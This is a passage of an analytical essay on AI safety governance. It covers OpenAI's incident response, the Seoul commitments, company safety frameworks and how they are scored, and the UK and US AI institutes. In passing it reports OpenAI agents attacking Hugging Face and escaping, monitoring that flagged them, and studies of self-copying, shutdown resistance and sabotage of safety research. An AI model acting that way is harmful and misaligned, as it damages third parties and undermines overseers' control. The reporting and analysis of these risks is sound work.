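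On the less favourable account, OpenAI acted after the harm. For a week it did not notice that its own agents were attacking another company, and its broadest halts followed that attack and the escape in September. Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. This suggests the monitoring could help in future incidents, though OpenAI knew what to look for in the replay. It also suggests that earlier monitoring might have prevented the breach, and the 2025 framework had already listed such monitoring among its possible safeguards.

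OpenAI also judged itself throughout. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in its internal systems that autumn, but nobody outside the company could block the training or the release under the framework.

The less favourable account fits July and September better, and the favourable one fits 7 August, when OpenAI restricted a model that had not yet harmed anyone. But that restriction came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and no one can say how firmly OpenAI would have applied its threshold without that attack. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither account well. OpenAI held the model back before any reported harm, but it did so at its own discretion, and outsiders cannot predict how it will use that discretion or hold it to a particular decision.

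These pauses were far from the general halt that the signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted. OpenAI stopped parts of its own work for days or weeks, until it was satisfied with its repairs.

### The missing rewrite

On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In its own post, OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. It does not appear to have published a rewritten version by the end of November.

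OpenAI published other documents that are easy to confuse with a revision of the Preparedness Framework. In May, before the incident, it issued a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union and calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. In October it revised its Model Spec, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a roadmap for how its models should behave. The November post on stages and safety cases explains procedures already in use but does not replace the Preparedness Framework's thresholds or its rule on halting.

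The old levels remained in force. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It was the second model OpenAI had released at that level, which in April 2025 the company had not expected to reach before updating the framework.

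## The Seoul commitments and the spread of company frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, when no law required them to. In May 2024 governments asked the rest of the industry to follow. At an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China.

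### What the companies promised

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company has to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It also has to describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds, assign roles and resources to the work, and report publicly on its progress, unless disclosure would increase the risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

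Under the fourth paragraph of the Seoul commitments, companies will continue with a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguards can keep it below them, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated these words in its press release.

The one-sentence statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023 did not call for a halt. A year later their companies agreed to halt work under certain conditions, so the written rule went further than the warning. It still required far less than the March 2023 letter had called for. Each company sets its own thresholds, assesses its own models and stops only its own work. The signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who should be able to do so. The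 text mentions only severe risks and does not use the words "catastrophe" or "extinction".

Unlike the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI later wrote, the commitments have no exception for cases where competitors are careless. But under a more general exception, the signatories' approaches to all eight paragraphs, including the one containing the commitment to halt, "may evolve" as long as the companies publish their reasons. Anthropic arguably stayed within this clause when it removed its general pause commitment in 2026, because it explained its reasons at length. That is a generous reading, since a promise never to do something means little if a company can change it just by explaining why. In any case, the commitments are voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking them.

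### Who has published a framework

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more companies had signed by 7 February 2025. A comparison of the lists shows four additions, 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA, which bring the total to twenty.

Twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework by early 2026. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading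 Chinese developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

Three of the twelve companies had frameworks before the Seoul announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind dates its first version 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. The other nine followed within about ten months, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary.

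### The common form

In March 2025, METR (2025) checked whether nine newer policies had the components it had identified in earlier ones, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on the use of a released model, and conditions for halting a release. These components make up the if-then structure that Anthropic first adopted.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google's tests have a lower alert threshold, meant to warn staff before a model reaches that level. Once a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and plans a response. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that arise earlier.

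Before Google releases a model externally that could help people do harm, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It doesn't require this before internal use or further development, though it does require adequate security for the weights. In judging the risk of a release, Google considers which other models are publicly available. It reasons that if they are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own model would probably add little risk. Google applies this argument from marginal risk to ordinary release decisions.

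Meta and xAI organise their documents differently, according to SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, for example to hold it to ransom, and lists the hacking skills a model would need. But the threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the attack. On a strict reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, the threshold might apply to neither, because each model's existence would mean the other was not unique.

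In August 2025 xAI set an unusually concrete limit for misuse: more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. That is well below the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 definition and OpenAI's 2025 one, and far below extinction. xAI also discusses loss of control but sets no comparable limit for it.

The table compares these two documents with those of Google, Anthropic (February 2026) and OpenAI (April 2025).

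| | Included by | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | All five | Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons in 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic dropped its references in 2026 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | OpenAI's threshold is a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| A model acting against people's intentions | Anthropic, Google, xAI | OpenAI studies self-copying and resistance to shutdown without a threshold |
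| Manipulation | Google | OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 |
| A halt | Meta and OpenAI; Anthropic in two situations | xAI only says it "may" shut a system down; Google sets conditions for continuing |

Companies agree most about the risks of weapons and hacking, where a human attacker uses the model as a tool, and less about the risk of models acting on their own. Cohere excludes that last risk from its framework, arguing that studies of it lack mature methods and clear threat models.

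### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from a scheme that Siméon Campos and others had adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Campos, a co-author of the study, had called responsible scaling policies "Risk Management Done Wrong" in 2023, so the criteria reflect a standard he had long thought the frameworks should meet.

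The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means it addresses the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three groups, another did it for the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. This produced 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons.

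One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk. A qualitative definition, such as a described scenario, is enough. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework linked its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". The company also expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because it considered the thresholds for them exploratory. The assessors gave it 10%, the score for showing only awareness of an idea. Meta scored 75% because it describes outcomes it must prevent in each domain, and xAI scored 50% because its figures cover misuse but not loss of control.

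Google has since changed some of this. Version 3.1 sets conditions for accepting a model that reaches the new Tracked Capability Level for misalignment. But Google can meet them by judging that its safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level", a phrase that doesn't specify the limit.

Stelling and colleagues weight the criteria and average them within each group. Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 12% in the four groups and about 20% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%) and Meta (21%). xAI scored 16% and Cohere was last with 8%.

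| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. Stelling and colleagues take the overall figure, three times the median, as a sign that companies could do much better now. I think this figure deserves less weight, as they partly concede, because a promise is easy to make if a company's models are nowhere near the threshold. Naver, for instance, scored 90% for having its board make final decisions but only 10% overall. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company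 outside the study's five leading developers.

Some of the lowest scores concern the dangers that most worried the people behind the 2023 warnings. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk, and every company scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The scores for halting are also low, although all twelve companies had signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50% for a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic was scored on version 2.2, before it removed its general pause commitment. Most companies therefore weakened the conditional halt of May 2024 when they turned it into their own rules.

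The study has serious limits. It assessed only the frameworks, so a careless company with a well-written document can outscore a careful one that writes little. It gave credit for describing a process without judging whether the process is any good, so even a threshold that is far too high can earn full marks. Assessors could also reasonably disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as the study discloses.

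The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. It has 33 indicators in six domains and covers many safety practices outside the frameworks. The winter 2025 edition rated Google DeepMind above Meta, while the SaferAI study rated Meta higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they score only explicit commitments and Meta's are more explicit. The index is also a small case of routinization, because an organisation that became known for an urgent demand now also issues regular grades.

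### Why the frameworks look alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become similar even when this does not make them more efficient. Weber had linked the spread of bureaucracy to competition and the need for efficiency. DiMaggio and Powell thought that states and professions had become the main causes. They argued that organisations become similar through coercive pressure from governments and others they depend on, imitation of admired organisations when nobody knows what works, and shared norms that professionals carry between employers.

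Governments applied some pressure in Seoul, but it was weak. Six signatories published no framework and suffered no formal penalty. Legislators in California and the European Union have since made frameworks part of the law, which should put stronger pressure on companies.

The evidence of imitation is stronger. Google writes that the wider discussion of such frameworks informed its own, and cites documents from METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government. Exceptions based on competitors' conduct also appeared one after another. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025, and Google DeepMind formally allowed arguments from marginal risk in September 2025. The documents do not show whether the companies copied one another or wrote similar clauses separately because they faced the same competition.

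Professional networks probably contributed as well. METR provides example frameworks in *Published company policies* and offers to advise developers considering one. SaferAI advised G42 and then scored the resulting framework. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea and later rewrote Anthropic's policy. Much of the frameworks' common form thus comes from a fairly small group of specialists, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's account better than one in which companies follow a prophet.

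The companies' frameworks share headings and a general structure, but what they promise under those headings differs greatly. On security measures for model weights, scores ran from 0% for xAI and Naver to 74% for Amazon. The median overall score was a third of what a company could get by copying the best existing provisions, and it would be higher if companies imitated one another closely.

### Formal rules and actual practice

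John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect them to, and gain legitimacy and support by doing so. When the structures get in the way of daily work, organisations keep them separate from that work and avoid close inspection. Anthropic's missing safety buffer was a minor case of this decoupling.

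The clearest example in the SaferAI study is xAI. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI had also published a draft framework that February with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and in August xAI published a final version without them.

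By removing the thresholds, xAI closed the gap between rule and practice by lowering the standard. This differs from the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which organisations keep an impressive rule and ignore it. xAI made other promises vaguer in the same revision. In February it had said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote that it "may" do so. Similarly, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates".

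Decoupling is therefore hard to measure by counting broken promises, because a company can avoid breaking a promise by making it vague. Stelling and colleagues allow that some revisions may correct poorly designed rules, and that internal practice may have stayed the same or improved. But they found no clear justification for these changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, although the Seoul text says companies will explain such changes publicly. (Google's version 3.1 does have a section on past changes.) They contrast the two companies with Anthropic, which published a long explanation in 2026.

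Meyer and Rowan's account does not fit every company. Anthropic built costly safeguards before releasing Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra under a written threshold. Frameworks that existed only to impress outsiders would not have had these effects. The account also does not explain why six signatories did not produce even a symbolic document. Perhaps they did not think they needed the approval a framework would bring.

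### Audits and comfort

Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals of verification. Auditors often check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work, because this is easier than checking the work itself. The audit then reassures people even if nobody has learned whether the work is good.

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic promised outside reviews that would cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff had written every required report on time without judging whether the model was dangerous. Stelling and colleagues scored this promise at 75% and G42's at 90%. G42 committed to yearly external audits of compliance and to seeking expert advice on its assessments.

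For most companies, however, Power's worry that audits give false comfort is premature, because the industry has so few of them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most outside checks are optional or cover only part of the framework. Even a limited check has some use, since a procedural audit might have caught xAI's missing model card.

Power's criticism applies to the scorecard too. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grades may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company could raise its score by improving the wording of its framework without changing its practices, and the study's method would not detect this.

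### Frameworks as a public standard

Stelling and colleagues also give reasons to value these documents despite their gaps. If one company commits to a safeguard, its competitors find it harder to claim that the safeguard is impractical. If a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it later accepts more. Stelling and colleagues could trace the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind only because the older versions were public, and METR could name the six companies without a framework because those companies had promised to publish one.

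This defence is convincing about disclosure but less so about enforcement. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to learn from than for holding them to account, mainly because so much of the language is discretionary. Weber thought rules made officials predictable, but a rule that a company "may" pause does not help predict whether it will.

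Penalties could make firm promises count for more, and California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to make fewer promises or word them more loosely. Lawmakers can limit this by specifying what a framework must contain, as the European Union's code of practice does for companies that sign it.

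## The UK institute from AI safety to AI security

Under all of these frameworks, companies judge their own models. In November 2023 the British government set up a public body to test the models from outside. Its first chair was Ian Hogarth, who had warned seven months earlier that AI might destroy the human race.

### From the essay to the Taskforce

Hogarth invests in AI start-ups and co-writes the annual *State of AI Report*. His essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the Financial Times in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. He wrote that such an AI "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" (quoted in Longreads, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, 2023). He urged companies to spend more on alignment research, work together and accept some government oversight.

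According to a press column that Today in the Markets reposted, he also called on legislators to question the heads of AI laboratories under oath about safety, and on governments to create an international agency for research on artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Cern physics laboratory. The columnist thought such an agency would remove the dangers of a race between private companies.

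The essay ends with a personal story, which is reproduced in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth's younger sister, a doctor, died in 2015 of an incurable brain tumour. His family had hoped for a new treatment, so he understood why people want to believe in a superhuman intelligence that could solve such problems.

Hogarth's warning is prophetic in most respects, since he forecast a catastrophe, demanded a change in conduct and drew on his own experience. But he was already asking for some of the routine that followed, because the international agency and government oversight he called for are Weberian offices.

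Ministers announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, in the same month as the essay, so the essay was probably not the reason for it. By the autumn Hogarth was its chair. In November the government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the institute as "a new institution established for the long-term", with Hogarth continuing as chair. In Weber's account, disciples build offices after their leader has gone, but Hogarth took office himself within months of his warning, and ministers decided what that office could do.

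### What ministers authorised

The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

The institute planned to cover four areas in its early evaluations. The first was misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The second was harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. The third was how easily people could defeat a model's safeguards, and the fourth was whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

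The department said the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The institute depended on companies for access to their systems. The leading ones had promised the Taskforce priority access, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

| Hogarth's essay | The founding mandate |
|---|---|
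| Slow the race | No limit on development |
| Question laboratory heads under oath | Companies share information voluntarily |
| Research general AI in an international agency | Companies keep building; the institute shares findings with other governments |
| Spend more on alignment research | Public money for safety research |
| Accept some government oversight | Outside tests, with no say over release |

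Ministers thus kept the research and part of the oversight but left out everything that would have slowed companies down. They also expected the institute to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in Britain. Minimising surprise is a modest aim for a body with this origin, because a government could achieve it by foreseeing a disaster that it cannot prevent. Hogarth's decision to take the job is still easy to defend under Weber's ethic of responsibility if he thought some public testing was better than none.

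Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, wrote in her foreword to the policy paper that the institute would move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards "the scientific and empirical". A year later the AI Safety Institute wrote more bluntly that "AI safety isn't sci-fi." It argued that if people worried that models might resist human control, someone should measure the risk. This argument fits well with what Weber meant by replacing personal insight with technical knowledge, although measurement works better for what current models can do than for what future models might do.

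Yoshua Bengio, the first signatory of the March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause, also took an official role. The British government commissioned him to chair a report on the state of the science, which the countries at Bletchley had agreed on, and the institute housed his secretariat. The terms of the job limited the report to describing the evidence, without policy recommendations, so he could not use it to repeat his call for a pause.

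Other governments, including the American one, set up similar institutes, and the institutes formed an international network in 2024. At Bletchley, governments had already agreed to share evaluation results, if they could do so safely, with countries where companies would deploy the models. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the network as one way the British institute contributes to safety standards. It also describes a British platform on which invited foreign partners can run standardised evaluations. Common tests would help governments compare results, but the network does not give its members power over developers.

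### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said at a security conference in Munich that the name would reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and the government added in its press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek contrasted this with the aim announced in 2023 of exploring every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control.

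The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the government also named fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Loss of control stayed within the institute's remit. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle cited Bengio's report on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said the country must not ignore these risks.

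Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". This is hard to reconcile with the press release, unless the institute was doing little work on bias by then. Freedom of speech was not one of the four priorities of 2023, and the closest subject was disinformation. This is a guess, but ministers may have wanted to reassure people who regarded work on disinformation as censorship.

The new name also conflicted with the government's earlier definitions. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers, and AI safety as preventing physical, psychological, social or economic harm from AI. Under those definitions, a model that helps someone make a nerve agent is a safety problem. In 2025 ministers used "security" to mean national security and public protection, which allowed them to keep catastrophic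 risks in the institute's remit and drop some of the social ones without disowning the earlier work.

The AI Security Institute continued some research on how models affect people. In April 2026 it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, and a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Sabotage of this kind is much closer to the risks people feared in 2023 than to ordinary crime.

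### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The renaming intensified a dispute older than the institute. The column that Today in the Markets reposted divides people worried about AI into a safety camp, which sees the problem in the technology and wants a technical solution, and an ethics camp, which wants to consider the technology's wider social and economic setting. People in the ethics camp have reason to object to the institute, because when a state tests whether models can escape human control, it makes that danger seem more credible and uses money and attention that could go to people AI is already harming.

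Critics of the change can cite the institute's founding paper. In it, the government wrote in 2023 that some risks "already manifest as harms to people today", while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". It listed biased advice from chatbots among the harms that had already occurred, but attributed concern about loss of control to "some experts". When the government renamed the institute about fifteen months later, it dropped bias and kept loss of control. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a sarcastic summary from the technology site The Register, which invited readers to enjoy their "biased, racist AI" as long as they did not use it for terrorism or sex crimes.

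The government replies, also in the founding paper, that only governments can run some of these tests, because the tests require "very sensitive knowledge". To tell whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which details an attacker would be missing, which states have good reason to keep secret. This work is difficult for a university, and a company cannot do it independently, but the institute can call on the defence and intelligence services and the government's defence laboratory. Other regulators, however, can handle bias under existing human rights, privacy and competition law.

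I find this reply convincing for weapons but much less so for loss of control, because METR and Redwood Research, both private groups, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026. It also works only if somebody else is dealing with the social harms. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights did not think existing bodies were enough, and in September it asked for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

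The line between present and speculative harms has also moved since 2023, when hacking with AI was largely a forecast. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The investigation was still under way. This supports the institute's early attention to misuse, but it does not settle whether AI could cause human extinction. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

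### From access to a published finding

The institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before its public release, but it can download an open model like anyone else. In its account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute described human uplift studies, which compare what a bad actor could do with a model and with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic used the same marginal-risk comparison in its first policy. The institute also described tests of AI agents, and to test for hacking ability, it simulates multi-step attacks.

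According to techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or sensitive information. The public therefore has to take much of this work on trust. It is trusting an office with specialist staff rather than one gifted person, but it cannot check the tests any more easily than it could check Hogarth's forecast.

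Two public letters on cyber security followed the institute's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. In April 2026 the institute found substantially greater capabilities in models such as Mythos (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, including finding weaknesses in computer systems. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to improve their basic security in his own letter in the Financial Times.

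Officials could use the Mythos finding to warn likely victims, brief ministers and prepare the state's own defences. Anthropic could use it to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, but the institute could not make the company do either. In 2023 the government had said only that it was developing processes for companies to act on the risks it identified. The finding had a quick and visible effect on businesses that might be attacked, but not on Anthropic.

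Five months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The leader of the Liberal Democrats questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. Britain had no statutory power to demand the model. Because the institute needs a company's goodwill to see its next model, it has a reason to be tactful about the current one, though there is no evidence that this has softened any published result.

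### Money, leadership and legal basis

Burnham took office in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and developing and testing ways to reduce them. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung became vice-chair in September and also advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

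The British institute began as a temporary taskforce but now has substantial funding. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. In October 2026 the UK government promised its institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

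In 2023, ministers promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. Karnofsky worried that companies have an incentive not to find danger, because finding it is expensive for them. The institute has the opposite incentive, because its budget is easier to defend if the danger is serious. Weber would have expected this of any staff that wants secure posts. Both incentives are worth keeping in mind when a company and the institute disagree about a model.

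The institute has no statute of its own. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that, without a legal framework for frontier AI, the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and its ability to recruit. The institute has most features of a Weberian office, including technical staff, a written mandate and superiors, but it has no authority over anyone outside the government, and a prime minister can reorganise it at will. Parliament has less control over it than the prime minister does. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked to meet the institute almost two months earlier and had received confirmation only that week.

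### A warning from the office

On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter to Burnham, at his request. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told him that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained highly uncertain. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and they thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes these passages.

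The letter's substance is close to that of Hogarth's essay, but the letter came from two officials who were briefing the head of their government and stated how unsure they were. Their standing came from their posts and from years of testing that Hogarth could not draw on in 2023. No test of existing models can establish what people will be able to control later, so the letter is partly a forecast. Critics who feared that the institute would lend state authority to speculative risks could cite the letter as an example. The institute's supporters could reply that a government would want to hear such a judgement from its own experts, including their doubts.

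The letter clearly helped persuade Burnham to act. He told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Financial Times had considered AI "largely peripheral" to him when he took office, according to The Week's press round-up, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Another commentator in the round-up credits both the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and their effects cannot be separated.

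### Plans for binding powers

British governments have come close to giving the institute a legal basis, but had not done so by late 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants developers to need a licence, says the government promised, in its response to a plan for AI growth, to make the institute a statutory body. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that month, "We will legislate wherever necessary", but he was speaking of cyber defence. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that he urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and that the government would examine how to identify and report near misses.

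The most detailed proposal came on 18 November from the same MPs who had struggled to get a meeting, now sitting as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds that British safeguards lack, among other things, statutory access to models and a "power to stop". The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a deployment, or suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

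The committee would keep this regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. Companies may speak more openly to the institute's scientists if those scientists cannot punish them. This division would also answer the complaint about state authority better than the present arrangement does, because elected politicians would have to say which risks count and defend the choice. But the regulator would still need the institute to judge what a model can do, and existing tests often leave that uncertain.

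Burnham did not adopt the plan when he gave evidence twelve days later. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles that he wants the G20 to accept in a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The principles are that humans should keep control of AI and be able to step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check on them, and the technology should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

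He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health and water, along with data centres and some IT providers. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and face tougher fines for cutting corners. Downing Street's summary of the bill mentions no duty for AI developers to give the institute their models.

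## The US institute from AISI to CAISSI

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate. According to *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, the institute had an initial budget of $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. The department created the institute at President Biden's direction, without a law from Congress. A 2024 Senate bill would have given the institute a statutory basis but did not pass.

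### Christiano takes a government post

In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Anthropic had credited Christiano with helping to create the format of its safety policy. He had also led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. A year before his appointment, in a post called "My views on 'doom'", he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure.

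The forecast is as grave as most of the warnings of 2023 and rests on his own judgement, but unlike Weber's prophetic type, he stressed his uncertainty and did not tell anyone what to do. His new job was much narrower than his forecast. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. Such tests can show whether a model helps a novice with a weapon, but they cannot confirm or refute an estimate of 22%.

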